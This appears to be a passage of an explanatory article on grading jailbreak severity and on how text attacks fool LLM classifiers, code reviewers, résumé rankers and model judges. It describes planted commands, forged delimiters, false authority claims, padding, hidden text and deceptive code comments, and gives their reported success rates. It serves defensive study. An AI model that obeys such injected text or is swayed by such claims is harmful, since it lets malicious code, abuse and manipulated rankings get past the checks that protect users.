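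Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a model jailbroken that month had found the flaw when, as the example assumes, no other tool could. The jailbreak would have given attackers something new and would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that the other models could do everything Fable 5 did.

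A few days before Anthropic published its outline, CNAS had suggested four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Most of them have close counterparts in CJS, but CJS has no axis for depth. Depth separates a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or hours of work by an AI agent. An attacker who wants a model to carry out an entire operation needs the long-lasting kind.

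At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. Earlier that month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria sound much like three of the four CJS axes.

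### Why grade by consequence

The practical argument for distinguishing between bypasses is that jailbreaks will keep coming. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and CNAS likewise considers such weaknesses fundamental to machine learning. If every bypass counted equally, a developer would not know which to fix first and a government would not know when to step in. In June, all users of a widely used model lost access to it for more than two weeks because of a finding whose severity nobody had agreed on.

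Those users included people who defend computer systems. Moussouris would not call the Amazon finding a bypass at all, but her argument about defenders still supports grading. Requests to find and repair flaws look much alike whether they come from a defender or an attacker. A developer who treats each one that gets through as a failure will keep widening the margin, and the model will become less useful for making software safer. A grade lets the developer leave a harmless gap open, or at least close it without hurry. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid or the banking system, Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

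### Who assigns the grade

In June, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models, interpreted the result and announced that its own safeguards had suffered only a minor breach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object to developers across the industry judging breaches of their own safeguards. Developers advertise that their models withstood outside testers, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation, and most grade reports against unpublished criteria. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even with those contacts, they find that companies listen to a report but dispute its severity and do not guarantee to act on it.

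Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is evidence about the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic graded this particular finding correctly. The company has also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise it because anyone can submit findings without signing a secrecy agreement, publish them after coordinating the timing, and warn other developers. They point out that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks still forbids participants to disclose findings without the company's consent.

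Assessors may not lower a CJS level, but this rule applies only after they have scored the axes, so an assessor who wants a mild result can still give a low score for capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the company would count the decision in published statistics. In the longer run, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

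FAR.AI has shown that outsiders can test safeguards without relying on the developer's word. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This supports Anthropic's general confidence in Fable 5, though passing one test doesn't guarantee that safeguards will keep holding. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

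CNAS would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models, judge its severity and base the response on the results. The government is not obviously neutral, though. An Axios report that Willison quotes described the dispute as partly a clash of personalities, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that restoring access might only require Anthropic to change its attitude. A fixed procedure with published criteria would restrain officials as well as developers.

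### A baseline that moves

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to block something today. Stopping Fable 5 from finding a flaw that any free scanner finds protects nobody, and it may hinder someone trying to fix it. Anthropic accepts that its baseline moves and offers Log4Shell as an example of the scale working properly. It likewise says its classifiers should stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but let it find those that many models can.

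Severity then depends on what the least careful developer releases. If a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every comparable jailbreak of Fable 5 drops in severity, although Fable 5's classifiers are no better than before. The draft does not specify whether the baseline includes only a rival model's normal behavior or also its behavior after someone has spent $300 on jailbreaking it. If jailbroken models count, several developers could each cite the others' jailbroken models, and the jailbreaks of all their models could score zero for severity.

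The result of the comparison also depends on how the assessor runs it. A model finds a flaw much more easily if someone has pointed it to the right file. In its account of the Amazon finding, Anthropic does not say how many attempts the other models had or how much guidance they received. A developer who wants to know whether its classifiers are improving also needs a measure that does not depend on which other models are available, such as recall on a fixed set of harmful requests.

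### Harmless misses that lead further

A researcher who finds a way past a classifier has good reason to stop at a harmless demonstration, because going further would mean extracting real attack code. The report then shows little capability gain, regardless of what the technique could have achieved. In the example with scores, suppose a new wording gets a harmless request that scored 0.5 past the threshold of 0.4. This shows only that the wording lowered the score by more than 0.1. The demonstration would look the same whether the drop was 0.15, which would leave harmful requests blocked, or 0.35, which would let some through.

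Skilled people can quickly extend a limited jailbreak. According to CNAS, Anthropic reports in its documentation for Fable 5 that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days.

Moussouris's account suggests that the Amazon finding had no such potential. If the model answered because the requests really were defensive, there was no trick that an attacker could reuse. Anthropic likewise says the technique gave access to just one borderline behaviour, but does not say in its post whether anyone tried the technique on requests from the prohibited or high-risk categories.

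The CJS draft partly addresses this problem. The breadth axis covers what else a technique works on, and assessors can raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous in combination with others. But an assessor who scores capability gain from a harmless demonstration may reach zero and stop before considering breadth, and it is unclear from the draft whether anyone can raise the level after that. The procedure CNAS proposes would help because it requires assessors to reproduce variants of the attack as well as the original. They could then try the technique under controlled conditions on requests the classifier must block, before deciding that the capability gain is zero.

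## Weaknesses in classifier prompts

An outsider who wants a particular label controls only one part of the classifier prompt, the text x. Ideally, the model would use x only as evidence about x itself. In practice, x can also change which task the model performs, which text it judges and how heavily it weighs a piece of evidence. Sometimes x stops the model from returning a label.

### No firm boundary between instructions and judged text

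Training teaches models to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing outside the model enforces this. Sultana and colleagues found that planted commands and fake answers got 38% to 100% of spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news past Llama 3 70B, depending on the dataset, but at most 6% past GPT-4o.

The position of the developer's rules can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five current systems to sort news articles into four topics, and planted text in the articles to make the systems return a wrong topic chosen at random. In one test, they put each article between two markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data. They then added a fake closing marker inside the article, so that the planted text seemed to come after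 the article. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna returned the attacker's topic for 89% of the articles when the rules followed the question, but for only 4% when identical rules were in the system message. The model can evidently distinguish the developer's words from the article's, but how well it does so depends on where the developer puts the rules, a choice many developers would think trivial. The researchers compared the two positions on this model only.

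Direct commands may now be the least effective way to exploit the weak boundary between a classifier's instructions and the text it labels. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had the small model gpt-4o-mini label security logs of network traffic. Intruders control part of these logs, such as the web addresses their programs request. When the intruder's text was a command to disregard the model's instructions, the model labelled none of 120 malicious logs benign. When the text imitated the end of the log and added a verdict, the model labelled 17% benign. Wrapping each field in tags and declaring the contents untrusted did not change that figure. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that training has specifically targeted the well-known phrases for overriding instructions. If so, a developer who tests a filter only with those phrases will overestimate its safety.

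### Attacks without test messages

In most research on evasion, the attacker can try many versions of a text on the target and keep what works. He et al. studied what an attacker can do without sending any test messages or knowing the model or the exact prompt. They devised three attacks and tested them on classifiers that detect negative film reviews, toxic comments, and promotions of illegal goods or services. The first attack adds false claims that the text is harmless, the second makes the text look like part of the developer's list of examples, and the third hides it among harmless texts.

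The table gives the attack success rate, in percentage points of lost recall, for the two models whose results they report in detail.

| Task | Model | Recall before attack | False claims | Imitated examples | Burying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Negative reviews | DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.9 | 19.6 | 87.9 | 97.9 |
| Toxic comments | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 | 69.2 | 88.4 | 83.2 |
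| Toxic comments | DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.0 | 8.0 | 82.2 | 40.8 |
| Illicit promotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 78.9 | 95.7 | 47.9 |
| Illicit promotion | DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.8 | 60.2 | 74.8 | 14.5 |

The study's headline figures, 95.3% on sentiment and 88.4% on toxicity, come from Llama 3.1 8B. They equal the model's recall before the attack, so the classifier caught nothing under attack.

The Llama figures probably overstate what a blind attacker would achieve. He and colleagues built each text without queries, but they tried many versions of every attack on Llama, and the table shows the best or nearly the best. An attacker who couldn't test would not know which version to pick. On illicit promotion, the relative success of imitated examples ranged from 18% to 100%, depending on the headings and label names in the imitation. The DeepSeek figures are a fairer test because the researchers reused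 the settings they had chosen on Llama. Imitated examples were almost as effective on DeepSeek, the larger model, as on Llama, while false claims lost most of their effect in two of the three tasks.

DeepSeek V3.1 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a leading model. Experiments by Yao and colleagues show that false claims still work on models from 2026. There is less evidence on whether imitated examples and burying still work on these newer models.

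He and colleagues also tried four older attacks that swap words for synonyms, misspell them or insert invisible characters. These methods normally query the target repeatedly to find out which words matter. Here they could query only a stand-in, a small language model that the researchers had trained for the same tasks. Most of the resulting texts lowered Llama's recall by at most a few points, and the most successful method lowered it by 8 to 12. This means that word swaps worked out on one model carry over poorly to another, not that language-model classifiers resist rewording. Sultana and colleagues let their attackers query a model and rewrite whole messages over several rounds. Their more elaborate method got 47% to 97% of texts past GPT-4o without inserting any commands.

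### Claims taken as testimony

Writers' claims about their own texts are sometimes good evidence, but the model usually can't verify them, so the label depends on how much weight the model gives them.

In the results above, claims that toxic comments were harmless had little effect on DeepSeek's classifications, but the same claim about illicit promotions often changed them. He et al. do not explain the difference. It may be that an insult is plain from its words, whatever the writer says about it, whereas the legality of an offer can depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the seller has a licence.

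Claims of authority or certainty can make an attack much more effective. Yao and colleagues appended a note that gave a false topic for the article and said editors had verified it. This changed 23% to 65% of the verdicts of gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. When they added a sentence that called the label certain and asked for full confidence in it, the note changed 99% to 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, He and colleagues found that overstated claims at the end of a text could work less well than plain ones, so bolder claims are not always more effective. Pandey and Bhujang got 68% of malicious logs labelled benign with text that posed as a message from the security team. Their text also included a command to give that label, but commands without the claimed authority had failed every time.

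In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had an AI agent write working code with a real flaw and then add comments that falsely explained why the flaw was harmless. Some comments cited invented test results or reports from analysis tools. The agent read the detector's explanation of its verdict and revised the comment to attack the assumption behind it, for up to five rounds. Across 125 flaws, this succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four detectors. The flaws remained visible in the code, and the detectors had found them when the comments were absent. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute this to the detectors' undue trust in claims they could check only by rerunning someone else's analysis.

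Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that deceptive comments had almost no effect. He tested eight models on 100 flawed programs, and the comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, with no statistically significant changes. Some of his comments cited outside safeguards that a reviewer of the code couldn't check either, so whether a claim can be checked can't fully explain why his results differ from those in *ALIBI*. But he wrote all the comments in advance and never revised them in response to a verdict. Wu and Nita-Rotaru likewise report that simple fixed comments were far less effective than revised ones. Thornton also tested much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, while two of the detectors in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and the other two on small specialised models. These two studies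 don't show how much of the gap comes from the attacker's persistence and how much from the models.

A reassuring claim can work even when it comes with no evidence and no request. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave four models files with known flaws and the repaired versions of those files. Telling the models beforehand that the code was free of bugs cut detection by 16 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength of the claim. False alarms changed little, so the claim had not made them more accurate. The claim was in the reviewer's own question, where a model has some reason to trust it. The researchers then moved it into the contributor's description of a code change, which an attacker can write. They got known flaws past GitHub Copilot in 35% of cases at the first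 attempt, and past Claude Code in 88% when they could revise the description.

### Text that resembles the labelled examples

Labelled examples give the prompt a pattern of alternating texts and labels, which an attacker can continue inside x. In the attack that He and colleagues devised, the offending text looks like another labelled example, and a harmless text follows it where the next text to classify would go. The model then labels the harmless text. If someone did this to the newspaper's filter, the insult to Martin would look already labelled, and ALLOW would be the right answer to a remark about the weather that followed.

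The attack works because the model recognises examples by their general look, whereas a program that reads structured data would require an exact format. The attacker's headings and label names therefore don't have to match the developer's. He also doesn't need to include a command or lie about the insult. Leaving examples out of the prompt may not help much, since the attacker supplies his own.

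A careful person who read the whole comment would still remove it, so when the attack succeeds, the classifier has missed a real violation. The attack is fairly conspicuous because the published comment would include the fake headings and extra text, though He and colleagues did not test whether readers or moderators would notice. Yao and colleagues tried a similar attack on 2026 models, using a forged end to the article followed by new rules and a new article. With protective rules in the system message, the attack changed at most 3 of 95 verdicts on Kimi-K3 and on Qwen3.8-Flash. They did not test it on models without such rules.

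### Dilution by length

Many criteria are about whether a text contains something. One threat is enough to break the newspaper's rule, however pleasant the rest of the comment is. If each sentence i had a danger score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the filter should remove a comment when

max(s₁, …, sₙ) > 0.5

A model that responds to the overall impression of a comment behaves more as if it averaged the sentences' scores. Suppose a comment has one sentence that scores 0.9 and sixteen that score 0.05. The highest score is 0.9, but the average is (0.9 + 16 × 0.05) / 17 = 0.1, and the comment passes. Real models don't compute either number, but He and colleagues think the quantity of innocent words sways them in much this way. In their tests on Llama, the attack's success generally grew with the number of harmless texts up to about sixteen, then levelled off or fell.

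For film reviews, however, the average is arguably the right rule. A careful person who reads one negative sentence among sixteen positive ones may well call the review positive. Most of the answers counted as errors in DeepSeek's 97.9-point drop on reviews may therefore be correct. Its losses on toxic comments (40.8 points) and illicit promotions (14.5 points) are better evidence, because a single offending passage is enough to determine the label in those tasks.

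### Cloudflare's experiment with malicious scripts

Cloudflare hosts small programs for its customers and checks them for abuse, partly with language models. In March 2026 its analysts found a script padded with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. The company then tested whether such comments work (*Threat report*, 2026). A small trial on short snippets suggested that they mostly backfired, so the analysts ran a larger one on whole scripts.

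Cloudflare took 100 scripts it had already blocked, mainly for phishing (52) and for running proxies or tunnels (35). It made 23 versions of each, inserting up to 1,000 deceptive comments in five languages at random points in the code, and asked models whether each version was malicious. Cloudflare reports using seven models and making 18,400 calls, but testing all 2,300 versions once each would take 16,100 calls with seven models and 18,400 with eight. It does not explain the difference.

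When the scripts contained 20 comments, one of the cheaper models fell from 90% detection to 67%, by far the largest change among the seven models. Another cheap model lost 5 points, one flagship model's rate stayed the same, and the other four models caught more scripts than before. The average detection rate barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to 74.6%, and Cloudflare concludes that most models came to treat the repetition as a sign of fraud.

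Cloudflare puts more weight on the comments' share of the file. The average detection rate was 67.3% for unaltered scripts and 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77% when they made up 1% to 10%, and to about 98% or 99% when they made up more than a quarter. The report concludes that deceptive comments are best at evading detection when they make up a small share of the file.

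The share of comments depends on the size of the script, however. Twenty comments are a large part of a short script and a tiny part of a huge one, and the models found huge scripts hard with or without comments:

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no added comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
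| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Average detection for the 64 largest unaltered scripts is about 51%. That is slightly below the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to small doses of deception, even though these scripts contain no added comments. Files that are more than a quarter comments are likely to be small, and the models caught 94% to 100% of small scripts anyway. Within each size band, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7.2 and +4.9 points, and the largest drop was in a band with three scripts. The deceptive comments may have had some effect, but comparing files by their share of comments provides very weak evidence of how large it was.

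Script size has a much larger effect. Detection was 12% to 18% for scripts over 3 MB, whatever the comments said. Cloudflare's two possible explanations are that the file exceeds what the model can read at once, or that harmless library code dilutes the malicious part. Only the second would be a weakness of judgment, because in the first case the model doesn't see the whole script. The models could take in between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so none of them read any script over 3 MB in full. The analysts shortened 47 scripts to make them fit. If they cut the malicious lines, a careful person who saw only the remainder might also have called it harmless.

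Large scripts may also do different things from small ones, as a phishing page built on a big software library does from a short proxy script. The analysts used the scripts unmodified. To measure dilution, they would have had to add harmless code to the same script in stages, while keeping it short enough for the model to read in full. He and colleagues did this with comments and promotions, so their results are better evidence for dilution, although Cloudflare's scripts are more realistic.

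The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every script in the collection was malicious or abusive. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. The 99% detection of heavily commented scripts may mean that models recognize the deception, or that they flag any program with so many odd comments, including harmless ones. One model's drop from 90% to 67% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It started far above the others and ended level with most of them. The comments may have deceived it, or it may have been flagging almost anything and the comments made it more reluctant. Testing harmless scripts with and without the comments would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

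### Text that software reads but people cannot see

Software usually extracts a document's text before the model receives it. This step may discard colours, font sizes and layout, so the model receives white words on a white page as ordinary text, even though a human reader would not see them.

Attackers can use hidden text to deliver the other attacks, whether a command, a false claim or a mass of innocent padding, without the usual drawback that people would notice. He and colleagues found that their burying attack was no weaker when the padding was in formats meant to hide it from readers. However, the format in their best setting for illicit promotion hides text only from software that reads pages aloud, so sighted customers would still have seen the padding.

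In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), Guo, Huang and colleagues put elementary arithmetic questions into PDF files with hidden instructions to choose a particular answer. Some models gave the planted answer, even to questions such as 3 + 2. On one question, OpenAI's o3 never chose a planted wrong answer, whether the instruction was hidden or visible, so hiding an instruction from people does not by itself make a model follow it.

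### Vague criteria and narrow margins

The newspaper's rule forbids insults but doesn't define them, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Much of that consists of cues such as swear words or a hostile tone, which an attacker can remove while keeping the insult. The more elaborate attack by Sultana and colleagues automates this. Against GPT-4o, it worked on 97% of hateful or offensive posts but only about half of the spam. This may be partly because offensiveness is a vaguer category than spam, but some posts may also have stopped being offensive when they lost their offensive words.

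Vague criteria also tend to leave the model undecided, and then a small push can settle the matter. Let p be the model's probability for REMOVE, and measure its leaning by the log-odds

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is positive when REMOVE is ahead. Suppose some irrelevant phrase lowers L by 0.5. A comment with p = 0.95 drops to 0.92, and the filter still removes it. A comment with p = 0.55 drops to 0.43 and gets published. Real phrases don't shift every text equally, but the example shows why the same phrase can be harmless in one comment and decisive in another.

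*One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) reports this pattern in models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Text irrelevant to the security policy reversed correct decisions to block, because the models had only narrowly favored blocking in many of those cases. This happened even though a written policy determined the right answer in every case. Renaming one of the options, without changing the material under judgment, could make a model approve everything it should have blocked. Outsiders can rarely change a developer's labels, but a developer may accidentally weaken the classifier by choosing a loaded name.

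*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) also links successful attacks to narrow initial margins, or to the attacker having written more of the text. Neither study compared vague criteria with precise ones, so the claim that more precise criteria would widen the margins is an inference.

### Answers in no valid format

A text can also make the model return something that is not a label. In Cloudflare's experiment, two of the flagship models sometimes produced garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 deceptive comments. But an invalid reply is not proof of an attack, because in one set of runs by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to choose an answer even when the file contained no hidden text.

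Whether such a reply helps the attacker depends on whether the software then publishes the text or holds it for a moderator. Researchers also differ in how they treat these replies when they score attacks. He and colleagues counted a reply without a label as a wrong answer, so an attack that kept the model from labelling an abusive comment counted as a full success. Cloudflare left malformed replies out of its comparison by share of comments, so such an attack got no credit there.

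Developers can prevent invalid replies by restricting the output to the listed labels, but the attacker wants one of those labels anyway. Pandey and Bhujang found that false claims of authority got 15% of malicious logs past gpt-4o-mini when they tagged the fields as untrusted, and 33% when they also restricted the output. They suggest that a model with few options is easier to push into answering "benign".

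Some models can only choose among options and cannot write free text. Wu and Lim tested one called Jev on 510 cases in which planted text was meant to make it pick a harmful action. Jev rarely picked the harmful action, and even attacks that used its scores as feedback succeeded only 3.5% of the time. But when Yao and colleagues searched for the most effective combination of ready-made phrases, they changed 78% of Jev's verdicts on news topics. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a low attack success rate on one task doesn't make such a model safe on another.

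### Which weaknesses need an instruction

Planted commands and imitated examples both exploit the weak boundary between x and the developer's text. Planted commands work only if the model obeys a command in x, while imitated examples contain no command and work only if the model mistakes part of x for the developer's own text. Better separation of the prompt's parts would address both attacks.

Dilution would still work on this imaginary model, and so would rewording that exploits vague criteria. GPT-4o is similar enough to illustrate this. In tests by Sultana and colleagues, it resisted at least 94% of planted commands in every collection, but missed about half or more of the texts reworded by their more elaborate method. Hidden text doesn't always contain an instruction, and invalid answers can result from either a command or too much text.

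False claims are harder to categorize, because a model can treat a claim as evidence without obeying anyone. But they became much less effective when Yao and colleagues told the models, in the system message, to disregard any statement in the article about what its topic is. The claim of certainty then changed only 1% to 3% of verdicts. A program that sorts news loses almost nothing by ignoring what an article says about its own category. The newspaper's filter would lose more under the same rule, because it would have to ignore the woman's explanation that she is quoting what a stranger shouted at her on the bus.

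## Scores and rankings: where persuasion becomes an attack

Many systems ask a language model for a score or a rank instead of a label. A model may grade an exam answer from 0 to 5, judge how well a web page answers a search query, or rank ten job applicants. Other software then turns the score or rank into a verdict by applying a cut-off, such as a pass mark or a limit of five interviews. As with labels, the writer of the text being judged prefers one verdict, but near the cut-off even a weak attempt to influence the model can change the outcome. Employers and examiners also expect people to make the best case for themselves, so it is harder than with labels to say which ways of influencing the verdict are illegitimate.

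### Small pushes near the cut-off

An irrelevant phrase changes a comment filter's verdict only in close cases, and a phrase that raises a score likewise changes the outcome only for texts just below the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the pass mark is 60 out of 100, and 50 applicants score at least 57 but less than 60. A phrase worth three points would get any of those 50 through but wouldn't change the result for the other 950. The average gain in score, which many studies report, is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts change. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), a test of models as reviewers of scientific papers, found that robust models mostly kept the same decision, although planted text still changed their scores.

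In a ranking, the cut-off depends on the other applicants. If five people get interviews and a phrase moves one applicant into the top five, someone else loses an interview. If the applicants are nearly equal, a slight but consistent preference in the model can determine the whole order.

### An empty boast in a pile of CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much self-promotion that adds no qualifications changes an applicant's rank. They gave a model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten artificial CVs, and asked it to rank the applicants from 1 to 10 without ties. They then added a sentence to one CV, either a boast that the applicant was exceptionally well qualified or a command to treat the applicant as superior to all the others, whatever the CV contained.

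The CVs shared a template, and years of experience stood for quality. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years, the minimum for the job. In a mixed pool, five applicants had ten years and the other five had the minimum. The researchers ran 100 rounds of each test and shuffled the CVs before each one. The table shows how many places the applicant rose on average and, in brackets, how often the applicant rose at all.

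| Applicant who added the sentence | Model | Boast | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.16 (86.2%) | 4.09 (85.4%) |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 (7.4%) | 2.36 (59.7%) |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.46 (59.2%) | 1.96 (79.0%) |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.04 (41.0%) | 6.50 (93.2%) |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 (13.6%) | 1.03 (49.0%) |
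| Five years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 (6.8%) | 2.64 (45.6%) |

Among equally matched applicants, DeepSeek put the boaster first almost every time. The average position among ten applicants is 5.5, so a move to first place gains 4.5 places on average, and an applicant who is already first cannot rise, which limits the success rate to 90%. The boast had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the command often worked. The model's two figures for the boast among equally matched applicants are hard to reconcile. An applicant can rise at most nine places, so a success rate of 7.4% gives an average gain of 0.64 only if nearly every success was a jump from last place to first.

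Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken manipulation on average. But when applicants gave DeepSeek the command, the more experienced ones probably gained less only because they had less room to rise. If the model otherwise ranks by experience, the ten-year applicants start in third place on average and can gain two places, while the five-year applicants start in eighth and can gain seven. The ten-year applicants gained 1.96 places and the five-year applicants gained 6.50, so DeepSeek seems to have put whoever gave the command at or near the top, regardless of experience. Quality did offer some protection against the boast, which failed more often than not for the less experienced applicants. But when it worked, it usually moved them above people with twice their experience.

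The researchers also let several applicants add the same sentence. Suppose the model places all k users of the sentence above the 10 − k equals who did not use it. The users' average position improves from 5.5 to (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

One user gains 4.5 places, five users gain 2.5 each, and ten users gain nothing. The benefit must shrink as more people use the trick, even if it sways the model every time. DeepSeek's success rate fell faster than this. With eight users, more than half should still have risen, but the measured rate was already close to zero. The sentence apparently has much less effect when most of the CVs contain it.

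A trick that no longer helps its users much can still hurt people who don't use it. In the formula's example, five users gain 2.5 places each, and the five applicants who added nothing lose 2.5 each. Baxi and colleagues did not study the effect on applicants like these. Their experiment covers only one job, two sentences and two models, neither among the strongest today. Real CVs differ in many more ways, which could make an empty boast matter less, or make its effect harder to spot.

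### Stray sentences in relevant passages

Search companies and researchers use models to judge whether a passage answers a query. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B as judges that score passages from 0 to 3. A passage should get a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, and a 2 if it has some answer, perhaps unclear or hidden among extraneous material.

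The researchers took the passages that each judge had scored highest and inserted a random, unrelated sentence. With the sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave 53% of the passages a 3 and 98% at least a 2. Llama gave 23% a 3 and 60% at least a 2. A 2 is a fair score for a good answer with a stray sentence, so the 98% is not good evidence of failure. The 3s are harder to defend, because a passage that opens with an unrelated sentence is not dedicated to the query. With hateful sentences, GPT-4o still gave 41% of the passages a 3, compared with 63% for random sentences of similar length.

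This attack uses a good passage to get unwanted text to the top of the search results, without raising the passage's score. An advertiser or propagandist could do the same, and wouldn't have to find a good passage to copy, because GPT-4o can write one. It gave a 3 to every passage it had written itself, at about 200 words each, despite the inserted sentence. GPT-4o seems to score the passage by its best part. This is the opposite of the mistake made by a comment filter that misses one threat among many kind remarks, which seems to give too much weight to the general impression.

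Tamber and Lin also tried repeating the query inside a passage, which does nothing to answer it. GPT-4o almost never gave a high score to random passages altered this way. But when they put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, 46% rose to 3, the top score, and about 6% fell.

### Attacks on models that judge other models

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, to compare products and to produce training data. Researchers call such a grader a judge. A company that wants its model to top a public ranking has much the same motive as a job applicant.

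Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems, where persuasion should not affect the score. They tried seven techniques, including flattery, pity, claims of expert approval and the suggestion that the judge had approved similar work before. Fourteen judge models scored the solutions from 0 to 5. Among the four models reported in detail, GPT-3.5 had the largest average rise from a single technique, 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 on one set of problems. Combining two techniques raised another model's average by up to 10.6%.

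The paper describes every judge as vulnerable, but its results for GPT-4o are mixed. Across seven techniques and six sets of problems, the average score GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of 42 cases. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered the average on all six sets, by up to 6.5%, while appeals to the effort behind the solution raised it on five. An applicant or student who tries persuasion on an unfamiliar model may therefore get a lower score.

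An attacker who can test a judge repeatedly is more likely to succeed. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) describe a program they wrote that alters only the style of an answer. It applies one of eight changes, such as a different length or tone, submits the result to the judge, and uses the score to choose the next change. After 25 rounds, the average score had risen by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on which of five judges was used. Standard prompt injections raised scores by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but the researchers allowed only one attempt for each.

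In a test on reviews of scientific papers, the program raised the average score given by DeepSeek-R1 from 5.67 to 7.63. Choosing the style changes at random raised it to 7.31, so much of the gain may come from repeated attempts. The average score given by OpenAI's o3-mini rose much less, from 7.43 to 7.67. The attacks also transferred poorly between judges because the judges favored different styles, although nearly all favored longer answers and more italics.

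Text can raise a score without being persuasive. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested the judge LMUnit-70B on 100 answers that a benchmark lists as the worse of two. Inserting tokens chosen for their effect on the judge raised the average score from 2.68 to 4.16 out of 5, and the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 from 38% to 81%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists a 2024 attack in which phrases of two to five tokens raised the scores of every text they were added to.

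Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 newer models on scientific papers containing a hidden command to write a positive review. They altered the font so that a person sees ordinary words where software extracts the command. The command raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to ratings high enough for acceptance, but its success varied sharply between model families.

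*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would change their verdicts under pressure. A single message claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27% of verdicts. This setup more closely resembles an appeal against a moderation decision than a first judgment of a text. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, which is consistent with pressure mattering most near the cut-off.

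### A boast, a string of symbols and a command

Suppose an applicant for the IT job can add one of four lines to her CV:

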